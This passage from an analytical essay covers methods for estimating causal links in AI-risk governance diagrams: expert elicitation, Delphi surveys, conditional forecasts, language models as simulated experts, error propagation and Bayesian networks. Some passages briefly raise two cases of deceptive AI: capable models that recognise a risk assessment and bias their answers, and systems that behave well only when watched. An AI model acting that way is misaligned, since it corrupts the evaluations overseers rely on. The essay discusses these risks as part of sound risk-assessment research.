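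The crowd's second most popular arrow, with 49 votes, ran from increasing solar radiation to more intense heatwaves. Salim and colleagues treat it as an illusion because solar radiation isn't really increasing. But more solar radiation would make heatwaves worse, so the arrow is correct as a claim about what would happen if solar radiation changed. The workers' error, if they made one, was about how much it has changed. Experts on AI could easily confuse the effect of changing a factor with how much the factor has changed. One might call the arrow from competitive pressure to misaligned behaviour strong because competition does a lot of damage wherever it is fierce, while another might call it strong because competition has become much fiercer lately.

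Salim and colleagues then redesigned the interface so that workers could see every factor from the start, and 101 new workers agreed more closely with the experts. Some of that improvement may come from how the researchers cleaned the data. They flagged workers who had drawn several arrows that the experts rejected, reviewed those submissions by hand, and removed the ones that looked careless or fraudulent. The check was sensible, since some people click at random for money, but it tends to remove people who disagree with the experts.

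For a few networks, people's judgements can be compared with a right answer. In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people about pairs of factors from a standard teaching example without showing them the network, in which eight arrows connect smoking and a visit to Asia with lung diseases and their symptoms. The participants' answers varied widely, and they disagreed much more on some questions than on others. Some participants gave nearly extreme scores throughout, while others were sure about some arrows and doubtful about the rest.

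Lin and colleagues point out that a person's confidence may not match how valid their beliefs are, and that an expert may know a few arrows well and the others hardly at all. In the small example, this suggests asking lawyers and inspectors about the arrow from the law to testing, and engineers about the arrow from repairs to behaviour. Very few people are experts on the whole chain, so one person's estimate of the law's total effect probably relies on a guess about at least one arrow.

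### Labels that readers interpret differently

Words such as "strong" add a further source of error because people can mean different things by them. In 1951 an official American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

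Labels on arrows can fail in the same way, and they can also make experts who agree appear to disagree. Suppose two experts both expect a testing law to add 50 hours of testing per system. If one uses "strong" for anything above 20 hours and the other for anything above 100, they will label the arrow differently and may argue about it. Asking for a number next to each label would show that they agree.

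*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) adds that vague predictions are hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and the damage stays flat, someone has to revise the model. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" can be defended after almost any result.

### Getting numbers from experts

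Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' estimates. One widely used version is the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. For the arrow from the testing law to testing effort, it would go roughly like this:

1. Each expert reads the same evidence and privately answers four questions: the lowest plausible number of extra hours, the highest, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies within the range.
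2. The experts see each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. The facilitator combines the second answers, usually by taking an average.

Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the facilitator has to put the ranges on a common scale before combining them. Suppose an expert guesses 40 hours, with a range of 20 to 70 and 60 percent confidence. To turn this into a 90 percent range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 10 to 85 hours. This is only a rule of thumb, but it prevents an expert who gives a wide range with high confidence from looking less certain than one who gives a narrow range with low confidence.

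The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and let people share evidence, not to produce consensus. The second round is private so that nobody has to concede a point in public.

IDEA usually gives every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The experts first answer "seed" questions, whose answers the facilitator knows or will soon know. For each question they give three values, which they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall into the four intervals about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time.

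If s₁ to s₄ are the shares that actually fall into each interval and p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares, the mismatch is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. With N seed questions, one can approximate it by comparing 2N · I(s, p) with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The table shows three invented experts who each answered 20 seed questions.

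| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 56% |
| Fairly precise | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 44% |
| Overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0% |

The method gives no weight to the overconfident expert, because the truth fell outside this expert's ranges for half of the questions, when it should have for only one in ten. This expert gives the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most authoritative in a meeting.

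Good seed questions are hard to find for AI policy. Questions about next quarter's model releases or benchmark scores are easy to write, but someone who answers them well may know nothing about how companies respond to regulation. Questions about effects would be better. Facilitators could ask experts to predict the results of unpublished training experiments, which would test their judgement of the arrow from testing to repairs. For the arrow from the law to testing, they might have to use evaluations of safety rules in other industries, and hope that people who understand how airlines or chemical plants respond to inspectors also understand AI developers.

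### SaferAI's method and its pilot

Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in managing AI risks. Their method uses IDEA as one part of a longer procedure. They developed it mainly for cyberattacks in which criminals use a language model, and it has six steps:

1. Choose a few representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of succeeding at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
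3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI model can do, mostly benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and calculating the total risk each time.

Someone could use the same procedure for a testing law by replacing the benchmark score in step five with a description of the law. Step three would be harder because, as Murray and colleagues note, scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline without AI, whereas criminals were attacking computers long before language models existed.

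To test whether expert review catches errors, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with the reasons for each, after falsifying three of the probabilities and their reasons. The expert objected to all three. More projects should copy this check, but a test with one reviewer is weak evidence, and catching planted errors doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right. The full procedure is also hard to carry out, because estimating one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work and few people know enough about both AI and the kind of harm in question.

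An earlier pilot shows how far such experts can disagree. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts about the step of an attack in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware. The experts started from a 25 percent chance of success without a language model. They then estimated the chance if the criminals had a model that could solve hacking puzzles up to a certain difficulty, measured by how long the fastest human team had needed. The organisers split the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation. The table gives the final estimates of the five experts who answered for every puzzle.

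| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| 123 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 244 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 330 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

For the hardest puzzle, group A estimated that the model would add about 47 percentage points to the criminals' chance of success, and group B estimated 13. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve such puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B replied that puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real malware development involves many connected problems.

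Discussion brought the experts within each group closer together but moved the two groups further apart. For the 244-minute puzzle, group A's estimates went from 55, 40 and 60 percent to 60, 55 and 60. Its spread fell from 20 points to 5, while the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. If the organisers had invited only group A, they might have taken the close agreement as a sign that the estimates were accurate. With so few people this is only an illustration, but it is a good reason to run at least two separate groups whenever there are enough experts.

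Averaging the estimates hides the split between the two groups. The mean of the five final estimates for the hardest puzzle is 58 percent, 12 points below the lowest estimate in group A and 20 points above both estimates in group B. SaferAI's later method handles this better because each random draw takes all its values from one expert. The resulting distribution can have two peaks, which would show a policymaker that the experts hold two different theories. Asking more experts wouldn't settle which theory is right, but an experiment could, for example by giving novices access to a model and measuring how much better they do on realistic tasks.

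Some of the disagreement was about what the question meant. The experts asked how good the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. After the workshop, the organisers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. A question about "a testing law" would leave even more details unspecified.

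### How much experts expect policy to help

One can ask experts for the total effect directly instead of estimating every arrow. A Delphi study came close to doing so in late 2025. In such a study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the others' answers and reasons in between. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over the next five years for each AI risk they knew about. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

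They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks, while under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to address them. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for four of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
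| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts therefore expected affordable measures to remove almost half of the catastrophic risk from misalignment. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into the larger risks falling by more percentage points, since they had more room to fall. The last column supports this warning, because the risk from dangerous capabilities fell by about ten points and the risk from misalignment by eight, but the misalignment risk fell by a slightly larger proportion.

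This is the nearest thing to a large survey on the effect of governance on misalignment, but it isn't a close match. The second scenario includes voluntary action by companies as well as government requirements. Saeri and colleagues described it briefly and acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different sets of measures. They also didn't ask which measures would work. An expert who pictured an international inspectorate and another who pictured a few voluntary standards could both have answered 9 percent, so the answers don't show how strong the effect of any particular measure would be.

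The wording may also have encouraged the experts to lower their estimates, because the word "mitigation" implies that risk is reduced. Their severity ratings were significantly lower with mitigation for all 24 risks, which shows that they consistently expected it to help. This result is weaker than it sounds because the same experts rated both scenarios and could see which one was supposed to be better.

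The absolute probabilities deserve less trust than the proportions. Specialists in a risk often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. They call the panel's estimates broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but a tenfold difference could easily change whether an expensive policy is justified. If the true probability of a catastrophe from misalignment under business as usual were 1.7 percent instead of 17, the same proportional reduction would prevent 0.8 percentage points of risk instead of eight.

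Adding the reductions for different risks would also count some of the same reduction twice, because competitive dynamics and misalignment have separate entries and some experts presumably included the same catastrophe under both.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

In a conditional forecasting tree, forecasters start with a question such as whether an AI system will cause a serious accident by 2030, add earlier events as branches, and estimate the probability of the accident along each one. The events that change this probability most are the ones most worth watching. Even if the forecasts are perfectly accurate, the change in probability on a branch labelled "the testing law passes" can have the opposite sign from the law's actual effect.

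Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a near miss reveals that AI systems are more dangerous than people thought. Parliament has a 90 percent chance of passing the law if the near miss happens and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The law halves the risk of a serious accident in both cases.

| | Chance of accident without the law | Chance of accident with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 50% | 25% |
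| No near miss | 10% | 5% |

If parliament passes the law, there has probably been a near miss, so an accurate forecaster puts the chance of an accident at 19 percent. If it doesn't, there probably hasn't been a near miss, and the forecast is 11 percent. But imposing the law regardless of events would reduce the chance from 18 percent to 9. The accurate forecasts make the law look harmful for the same reason as in the earlier example of countries that regulate because they have had incidents.

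Decision markets have the same weakness. Traders in these markets bet on the outcome under each policy, and the organisers cancel the bets on whichever policy isn't chosen. Traders who understood the situation perfectly would put the chance of an accident at 19 percent with the law and 11 percent without it. A parliament that followed these prices would reject the law, even though it halves the risk.

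One remedy is to add the near miss to the tree as its own branch, which works if the forecasters can name every event that influences both the vote and the danger. Another is to decide occasionally by lottery whether the law passes, and to pay out bets only on those occasions. Traders would then be betting on the effect of the law itself. But few parliaments would pass a law by lottery, and traders may not think hard about bets that will almost certainly be cancelled.

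An interviewer can also ask about an intervention directly: "Suppose a court unexpectedly imposed this law next month and nothing else had changed. How likely would an accident be?" This is the right question for a causal diagram, but usually nobody can score the answers, because courts don't impose testing laws at random. Conditional forecasts can be scored but don't measure effects, so it is hard to find out who is good at judging policies rather than predicting events.

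### Language models as judges

Claude generated most of the lines in Gooen's overview diagram of AI risk. People use language models for this because the models can draw diagrams much faster than experts can, but the arrows may not be reliable.

Murray and colleagues tried using language models in place of experts in their six-step method. They instructed a model to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, such as the leader of a team that stages mock attacks. Each simulated expert analysed the benchmark task, proposed a range, criticised it for over- or underconfidence, and gave an estimate. The final result was the average of the five estimates. Results based on two different benchmarks of similar skills were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the estimator was internally consistent, but it could still be wrong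 by the same amount every time.

Other tests, which they attribute to Quarks and colleagues, found that the estimates moved in sensible directions. The estimated help to criminals rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks and changed coherently with the attackers' skill and the victim's defences. The estimates also matched those of one of two groups of human experts, but that doesn't show that the group was right. When human groups disagree, a model can hardly avoid being closer to one of them. Jackson and colleagues, in their report on a workshop with 22 experts on AI risk modelling, call the results coherent and plausible in direction, but say that researchers still need to show that they are accurate in absolute terms.

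Five simulated experts also provide much less information than five people, because they share the same training and presumably many of the same errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the formula given earlier makes five of them equivalent to 1.2 independent judges, and a hundred to hardly more. A narrow spread between the personas is therefore weak evidence about how uncertain the estimate is. Using models from different developers might help, to the extent that the developers trained them on different material.

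Models aren't always a good guide to their own reasoning either. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 events such as a possible airline bankruptcy, many times each. They compared pairs of forecasts to find the factual questions on which the model's arguments differed and which could have changed its conclusion. They also asked models to name these questions in advance. The questions named in advance overlapped with those found by comparing forecasts less than they would have if the researchers had shuffled the two lists together at random.

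Part of the mismatch may come from how specific the questions were. For one game, a model predicted that free throws might be decisive, while its forecasts differed on how many turnovers a team had forced in a particular earlier match. For the events, the model that named the questions also hadn't seen the search results used in the forecasts. But for the basketball games it had read all the same scouting reports, and the mismatch remained. The study suggests that asking a model once which factors matter is a poor way to find out what its judgement depends on, though it doesn't test whether models draw correct causal diagrams.

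The number of such questions also grew as the researchers added forecasts. For the basketball games, it rose from about four distinct questions with two forecasts to 28 with nine, and showed no sign of levelling off. Someone who asks a model for a single diagram of AI governance gets one sample from a wide range of diagrams it could have drawn. Asking twenty times and recording how often each arrow appears would be more informative. An arrow that appears in 19 of the 20 diagrams is at least stable for that model, while one that appears in six could be there by chance.

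The participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were divided about simulated experts. The argument in favour was mostly practical, because people who understand both AI and a particular risk are rare, and structured interviews with them are slow and expensive. Some research was also encouraging. AutoElicit uses a language model to produce starting assumptions for statistical models, though its developers tested it on well-defined problems such as medical classification, which are very different from estimating the effects of an AI law. Another study found that models' estimates can be informative but differ from one model to another. It also found that the estimates favour situations that are common in the models' training data, which would not include a law that no country has passed.

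The most serious objection to using a language model to estimate the risks of language models is circularity, since the model is similar to what it is assessing and may share its faults. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models could also recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and bias their answers. This worry is especially strong for misalignment. A model's estimate of how much a strict testing law would reduce misaligned behaviour is most useful if the model is well aligned, but the diagram is supposed to help us judge whether models are well aligned.

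A model's judgements can also be circular because it learns from published papers, forum posts and wikis, including the diagrams that people have already drawn. If the model draws an arrow from racing to weaker safety testing, it may be repeating Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument, so the arrow is not a reliable second opinion.

Jackson and colleagues point out that policymakers may also distrust a machine's estimate even where it is better than a person's, and they suggest combining models with human supervision. It would be sensible to let a model propose a long list of arrows, with reasons for and against each, and to let people decide which to keep and how strong they are. An expert can then reject a bad suggestion in a few minutes, whereas a wrong strength estimate from the model might go straight into a policy.

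### Checking judgements without waiting for a disaster

Engineers can check a flood-risk model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues explain that models of catastrophic AI risk can't be checked this way, because the catastrophes haven't happened and the models are meant to prevent them. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, sources differ a lot in how much damage they report, and records often don't say whether the attackers used AI.

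The workshop's participants proposed partial substitutes. One is to vary each judgement and see how much the result changes, which shows where errors would matter but not whether there are any. In the small example with path coefficients, doubling the strength of the arrow from the law to testing raises the total effect of competition only from 0.43 to 0.47, but it doubles the effect of the law. A rough guess about that arrow is therefore accurate enough for estimating the effect of competition, but not the effect of the law.

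Another substitute is to test one arrow at a time. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing experts' estimates with the results of controlled trials, such as those that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers. Researchers could test the arrows near the end of the small example by retraining a model and seeing what changes. Experts would write down their predictions before each experiment. Testing the arrow from the law to testing would require something like the randomised inspections described earlier. Experts could predict how much more testing the closely inspected companies would do, and researchers could check those predictions within a year or two.

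Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording the assumptions behind each estimate, the evidence for them, and how confident the experts were. Most participants thought estimates should be reviewed when important new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule. For example, an estimate that a testing law adds 40 hours per system may assume that people do the testing. If developers hand the work to AI agents, hours no longer measure effort in the same way, and the experts should re-estimate the arrow's strength, even if they last did so a month ago.

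## Choosing between governance levers when the diagram is uncertain

Governments usually have to choose between levers before anyone has measured the strength of the diagram's arrows, so they rely on rough estimates. Errors in these estimates build up along a path, but they can change the ranking of the levers only if they affect some levers more than others.

### How error grows along a path

In the small example, the testing law (L) reaches misaligned behaviour (M) through three arrows, L → T → F → M, and its effect is the product of their strengths. Suppose experts know each strength to within a factor of 2. If all three estimates are too high together, or too low together, the product can be wrong by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Independent errors partly cancel, because they grow only with the square root of their number on a logarithmic scale. The product is then accurate to within a factor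 of

2^√3 ≈ 3.3

at the same level of confidence as each strength. With the path coefficients assumed earlier, the law's effect is −0.12, so its plausible range is about −0.04 to −0.40 with independent errors and −0.015 to −0.96 with shared ones. The truth is probably somewhere in between. An expert who is too optimistic about developers, for example, may overestimate both how much they will test and how many faults they will fix.

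Experts can also get the sign of an arrow wrong. If each sign is right with probability p, independently of the others, then a path of n arrows has the right sign with probability

½ [1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ]

If each arrow's sign has an independent 90 percent chance of being right, a path of three arrows has the right overall sign about 76 percent of the time. All three signs are right 72.9 percent of the time, and in another 2.7 percent of cases exactly two are wrong and cancel each other out. A path of six arrows has the right overall sign only 63 percent of the time.

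Murray and colleagues discuss a similar problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. High confidence in the main claim requires very high confidence in every claim it depends on. To be 90 percent sure that three independent claims are all true, one has to be about 96.5 percent sure of each. Murray and colleagues believe that ranges and simulation still allow confident statements about overall risk. That seems right for modest statements, such as that a law would prevent at least 1 percent of incidents. But if an arrow has the wrong sign, every run of the simulation will repeat the error.

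Comparing two levers is often easier than estimating the effect of either. Suppose the alternative to the law is a subsidy for testing. Both work through T → F → M, so errors in those two arrows cancel, and only errors in the arrows into T affect the comparison. If the errors are independent, the ratio of the two effects is accurate to within a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7. If the levers had three arrows each and shared none of them, the factor would be 2^√6, or about 5.5.

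### A ranking from QURI's ratings

QURI's Longterm Wiki rates factors out of 100 for how changeable they are and for their impact on existential risk. Multiplying the two ratings gives a simple priority score, although QURI doesn't combine them this way.

| Factor | Changeability | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 45 | 85 | 3,825 |
| AI governance | 55 | 60 | 3,300 |
| Lab safety practices | 65 | 50 | 3,250 |

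Governance would rank first, with a score of 3,900, if its changeability were 65 instead of 55, and last, with 3,240, if it were 54. The wiki lists the uncertainty about governance as moderate, at 50 out of 100, and it would be hard to defend 55 over either alternative.

Multiplying the scores also treats an impact of 80 as twice as large as an impact of 40. If every ten points meant a doubling instead, technical safety would have 5.7 times the impact of governance, and governance would still rank lower even with a changeability of 100. Small changes in the scores therefore affect the ranking a lot under the first reading of the scale but hardly at all under the second.

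A more basic problem is that the three factors interact. The wiki lists governance separately from lab practices, but a testing law works by changing what labs do, and a government can also fund technical research. Part of governance's impact therefore comes through the other two factors. Progress on one factor can also make another more valuable. If better technical methods raised the testing-to-repairs coefficient from 0.6 to 0.9, the law's effect would grow from −0.12 to −0.18. A minister who read the table as a contest between factors might cut funding for research that would make the law more effective.

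### Acting upstream or downstream

One argument for acting upstream is that an upstream factor can affect the outcome along many paths. In the small example, competitive pressure affects misaligned behaviour directly, through the law and through testing, so reducing it would help along all three paths. It might also help along paths missing from the diagram.

Upstream changes may also last longer. Convergence Analysis points out that holding the risk of existential catastrophe at a constant low level isn't enough in the long run, because a risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 63 percent over a century. If the annual risk started at 1 percent but halved every ten years, the total would be only about 18 percent. Changing developers' incentives might produce such a decline, but a downstream safeguard that catches a fixed share of failures won't if developers keep building more dangerous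 systems.

The main argument for acting downstream is that fewer uncertain links separate the lever from the outcome. The testing law acts through three arrows, whereas only one links the outcome to a monitoring rule that requires someone to check an AI system's risky actions before the system carries them out. Suppose the law would prevent 12 incidents out of 100 if all three of its arrows have the right sign, and the monitoring rule would prevent 8 if its single arrow does. If an odd number of a lever's signs are wrong, it causes as many incidents as it would otherwise have prevented. The table shows the expected number of incidents prevented.

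| Chance that each sign is right | Testing law | Monitoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 95% | 8.7 | 7.2 |

The law is better only if each sign has more than about a 91 percent chance of being right. This comparison is fair only if both paths show the same level of detail. The monitoring rule's single arrow may leave out two links, since companies have to comply and the people doing the checks have to notice what is wrong.

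Several paths provide some protection against wrong signs. If a lever worked through three separate paths of equal size, each with a 76 percent chance of having the right sign, its chance of doing more harm than good would be 15 percent instead of 24 percent. But paths from an upstream lever usually begin with the same arrow. A merger policy meant to reduce competition could increase it by creating two large, evenly matched companies, which would reverse the policy's effect through every path that follows. If that first arrow has a 10 percent chance of having the wrong sign, adding more paths can't bring the chance of net harm below 10 percent.

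Downstream measures also tend to show results sooner. If a monitoring rule fails, incident reports may reveal it within a year, while a failed competition policy might take five years to recognise. A government planning for the next ten years would have nine left to correct the first mistake and five to correct the second. But the feedback is quick only if someone collects the reports and has a reason to act on them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) observes that safety standards can be slow to respond to risks people haven't chosen, because those who control the technology are not the ones it harms.

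Upstream action is better when the early causal links are well established, most paths affect the risk in the same direction, and there is time to wait for results. Downstream action is better when those links are doubtful or the danger is close. Convergence Analysis suggests that starting with whatever is tractable may be best, to allow time for a more lasting solution. In the small example, that could mean introducing the monitoring rule now and working on competition over the following decade.

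The best point to act may also be in the middle of the diagram. Murray and colleagues recommend looking for bottlenecks, such as a capability that opens up a set of paths to harm. They describe a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks by Rodriguez and colleagues, who counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of the attack's total resources. The small example has no bottleneck between competition and misaligned behaviour, because the arrow C → M connects them directly.

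### Finding the uncertainties that matter

A minister who doesn't trust the figures of 12 and 8 can replace them with bounds. If the signs are right and the errors are independent, the law would prevent between 3.6 and 40 incidents and the monitoring rule between 4 and 16. These ranges overlap, so they don't settle the choice, but they can rule out weaker options, such as a voluntary pledge that would prevent between 0.5 and 3 incidents. Even the pledge's best case is below the monitoring rule's worst case. The choice between the law and the monitoring rule depends on the minister's attitude to risk, because the law has a much better best case but a slightly worse worst case.

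Sensitivity analysis varies each estimate in turn to show which ones the choice depends on. At the central estimates, the law prevents four more incidents than the monitoring rule.

| Input | Law's advantage if the input is half as large | Law's advantage if it is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the law's three arrows | −2 | +16 |
| The monitoring rule's arrow | +8 | −4 |
| Harm per incident | Same order | Same order |

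A tornado plot shows such results as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. The law's arrows have the longest bars here, but whether a bar crosses zero matters more for a decision. Harm per incident has no effect on the choice between these two levers, however uncertain it is, though it could affect whether either is worth its cost.

Changing one input at a time can miss combinations of changes that would alter the decision. If only one of the law's three arrows is 20 percent weaker than estimated, the law still prevents 9.6 incidents and remains the better choice. If all three are 20 percent weaker, it prevents 6.1 and the monitoring rule is the better choice. A Sobol analysis accounts for such combinations by varying all the inputs together and dividing the variance of the result among the inputs and their interactions. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used both one-at-a-time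 and Sobol analysis on a network learned from survey answers, for instance to find what most influenced whether respondents had heard of EU regulation.

Sensitivity analysis can also keep scenario planning manageable. Scenario planners look for a policy that works across several possible futures, but the number of futures grows quickly. Convergence Analysis cites a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 uncertain features of AI development, which could combine in 15,116,544 ways. A minister choosing between two levers needs to consider only the scenarios that change which lever is better.

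Once analysts know which estimates matter, they can ask how much improving them would be worth. The value of information is the expected result of deciding after learning something, minus the expected result of deciding without it. Suppose the minister thinks developers are equally likely to take the inspectors seriously or not. The law would prevent 20 incidents if they do and 4 if they don't, while the monitoring rule would prevent 8 either way.

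- **Deciding now:** the law is the better choice and prevents 12 incidents on average.
- **Deciding after learning the truth:** the minister would choose the law in the first case and the monitoring rule in the second, preventing (20 + 8) / 2 = 14 on average.

Perfect information is therefore worth two incidents out of 100. A pilot scheme that gave the right answer 80 percent of the time would be worth much less. After a bad result, the law's expected benefit would be 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2 incidents, so the minister would switch to the monitoring rule, but the average gain over both possible results is only 0.4 incidents. If the pilot were right 75 percent of the time, the two levers would have equal expected benefits after a bad result. The pilot would then be worth nothing, because the minister would learn something about the law but not enough to change the decision.

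Sometimes the unknown is a result of the policy itself. For example, nobody can observe how much testing a law produces before deciding whether to pass it. *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, a conference paper from the 1990s, shows how to redraw the diagram so that the uncertainty lies in how developers would respond to each decision. How they would respond is already fixed before the vote, although nobody can observe it fully. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* adds that a test of this response can be worth no more than knowing the response itself. For the minister, no pilot could be worth more than two incidents out of 100.

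What to learn first depends on how well people understand the problem. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, a study of Ebola, explains that a new disease requires research on how it spreads before anyone can identify useful measures. With a familiar disease in a new place, the bigger unknown may be how well the measures will work there. Common faults in AI systems resemble the familiar disease, because developers already know how to repair many of them and the uncertainty is mostly about how developers will respond to a law. Systems that behave well only when someone is watching are closer to the new disease.

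### Bayesian networks for thresholds and policies

A Bayesian network combines these tools in one model. It is a directed acyclic graph in which each factor has a few possible states, such as low, medium and high. Each factor has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the factors with arrows into it. When an analyst enters a new fact, software updates the probabilities throughout the network. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) represents its scenarios for AI-assisted attacks this way.

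In their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI system's cyber risk becomes intolerable. Developers already publish thresholds, but most describe what a model can do and few include numbers. One exception is the developer Magic, whose threshold includes a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. Jackson and colleagues would break each threshold into measurable factors. In their phishing example, these include an AI model's command of language and the quality of email filters, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

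A government could add a node for each policy it is considering. To predict a policy's effect, the analyst must treat it as an intervention, not an observation. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*, another paper from the 1990s, warns that this works only if the network's causal structure is right. Jackson and colleagues suggest finding the most important levers by varying the root nodes, but this would overlook the law in the small example, because competition has an arrow into it and so is not a root node.

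The tables are the main practical difficulty. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, give the number of probabilities that one table requires:

N = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ) × (s_c − 1)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the numbers of states of the n factors with arrows into the node, and s_c is the number of states of the node itself. If repairs, competition and misaligned behaviour each have three states, the table for misaligned behaviour needs 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 probabilities. Each yes-or-no policy with its own arrow into misaligned behaviour doubles this number, so four such policies raise it to 288. An expert who spent five minutes on each probability would need 24 hours to fill in this one table.

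The noisy-OR model described earlier avoids this growth by assuming that each cause acts independently, which sometimes works well. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, a paper from the 1980s, describes a network for diagnosing problems in apple trees. Its builders assessed all eight combinations of three causes of late growth, then found that the independence assumption gave almost the same table. Drury and colleagues think the assumption is often too strong, and propose sorting the causes into groups so that causes can interact within a group but not across groups. With six yes-or-no causes and a yes-or-no outcome, the full table needs 64 probabilities, while three pairs need 12. A testing law and a liability rule could form one pair, since developers might test more carefully if a court could later see the results.

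Jackson and colleagues note that analysts have to regularly review a finished network's structure as well as its numbers, and that some of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in exaggerating threats. They also acknowledge that statistics can't determine how much risk is intolerable, which is a question for society.

Checking a risk against a threshold requires more accuracy than ranking safeguards. Suppose a regulator must act if the yearly chance of a major incident exceeds 5 percent, and a network's estimate is 4 percent, accurate to within a factor of 3.3. The true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent. In their report on the risk-modelling workshop, Jackson and colleagues suggest that thresholds may require cautious upper estimates, which would lead this regulator to act. They think an estimate that gets only the direction right may be good enough for choosing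 between safeguards.

### Using several models

The workshop's participants nearly agreed that AI risk needs several models instead of one. One reason is that different questions call for different models. A regulator enforcing a threshold needs a model that is accurate near the cut-off, while a minister comparing laws needs one with the right causal paths. The other reason is that nobody knows which structure is correct. Jackson and colleagues argue that similar results from models with different assumptions should raise confidence in those results, while conflicting results show which assumptions matter. They add that agreement on the ranking of policies may matter more than accurate numbers.

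A study of COVID-19 supports this. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 teams to predict what would happen if an American county of 100,000 people reopened its workplaces at different times. The teams' 17 models predicted very different numbers of infections, but all ranked immediate reopening worst on that measure. The combined estimate was 48,100 infections if workplaces reopened immediately and 8,527 if they stayed closed for six months.

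Shea and colleagues had not expected such consistent rankings. But the options differed mainly in how long workplaces stayed closed, and almost any model in which contact spreads disease will predict less disease with longer closure. AI policies have no such natural order. When Shea and colleagues compared the projections with data from 84 similar counties that had stayed closed, the median number of deaths was 48, against a projected 73. This comparison is a useful check on the projection for one option, but it doesn't test the ranking. The ranking also reversed when the goal was to minimise the number of days workplaces were closed.

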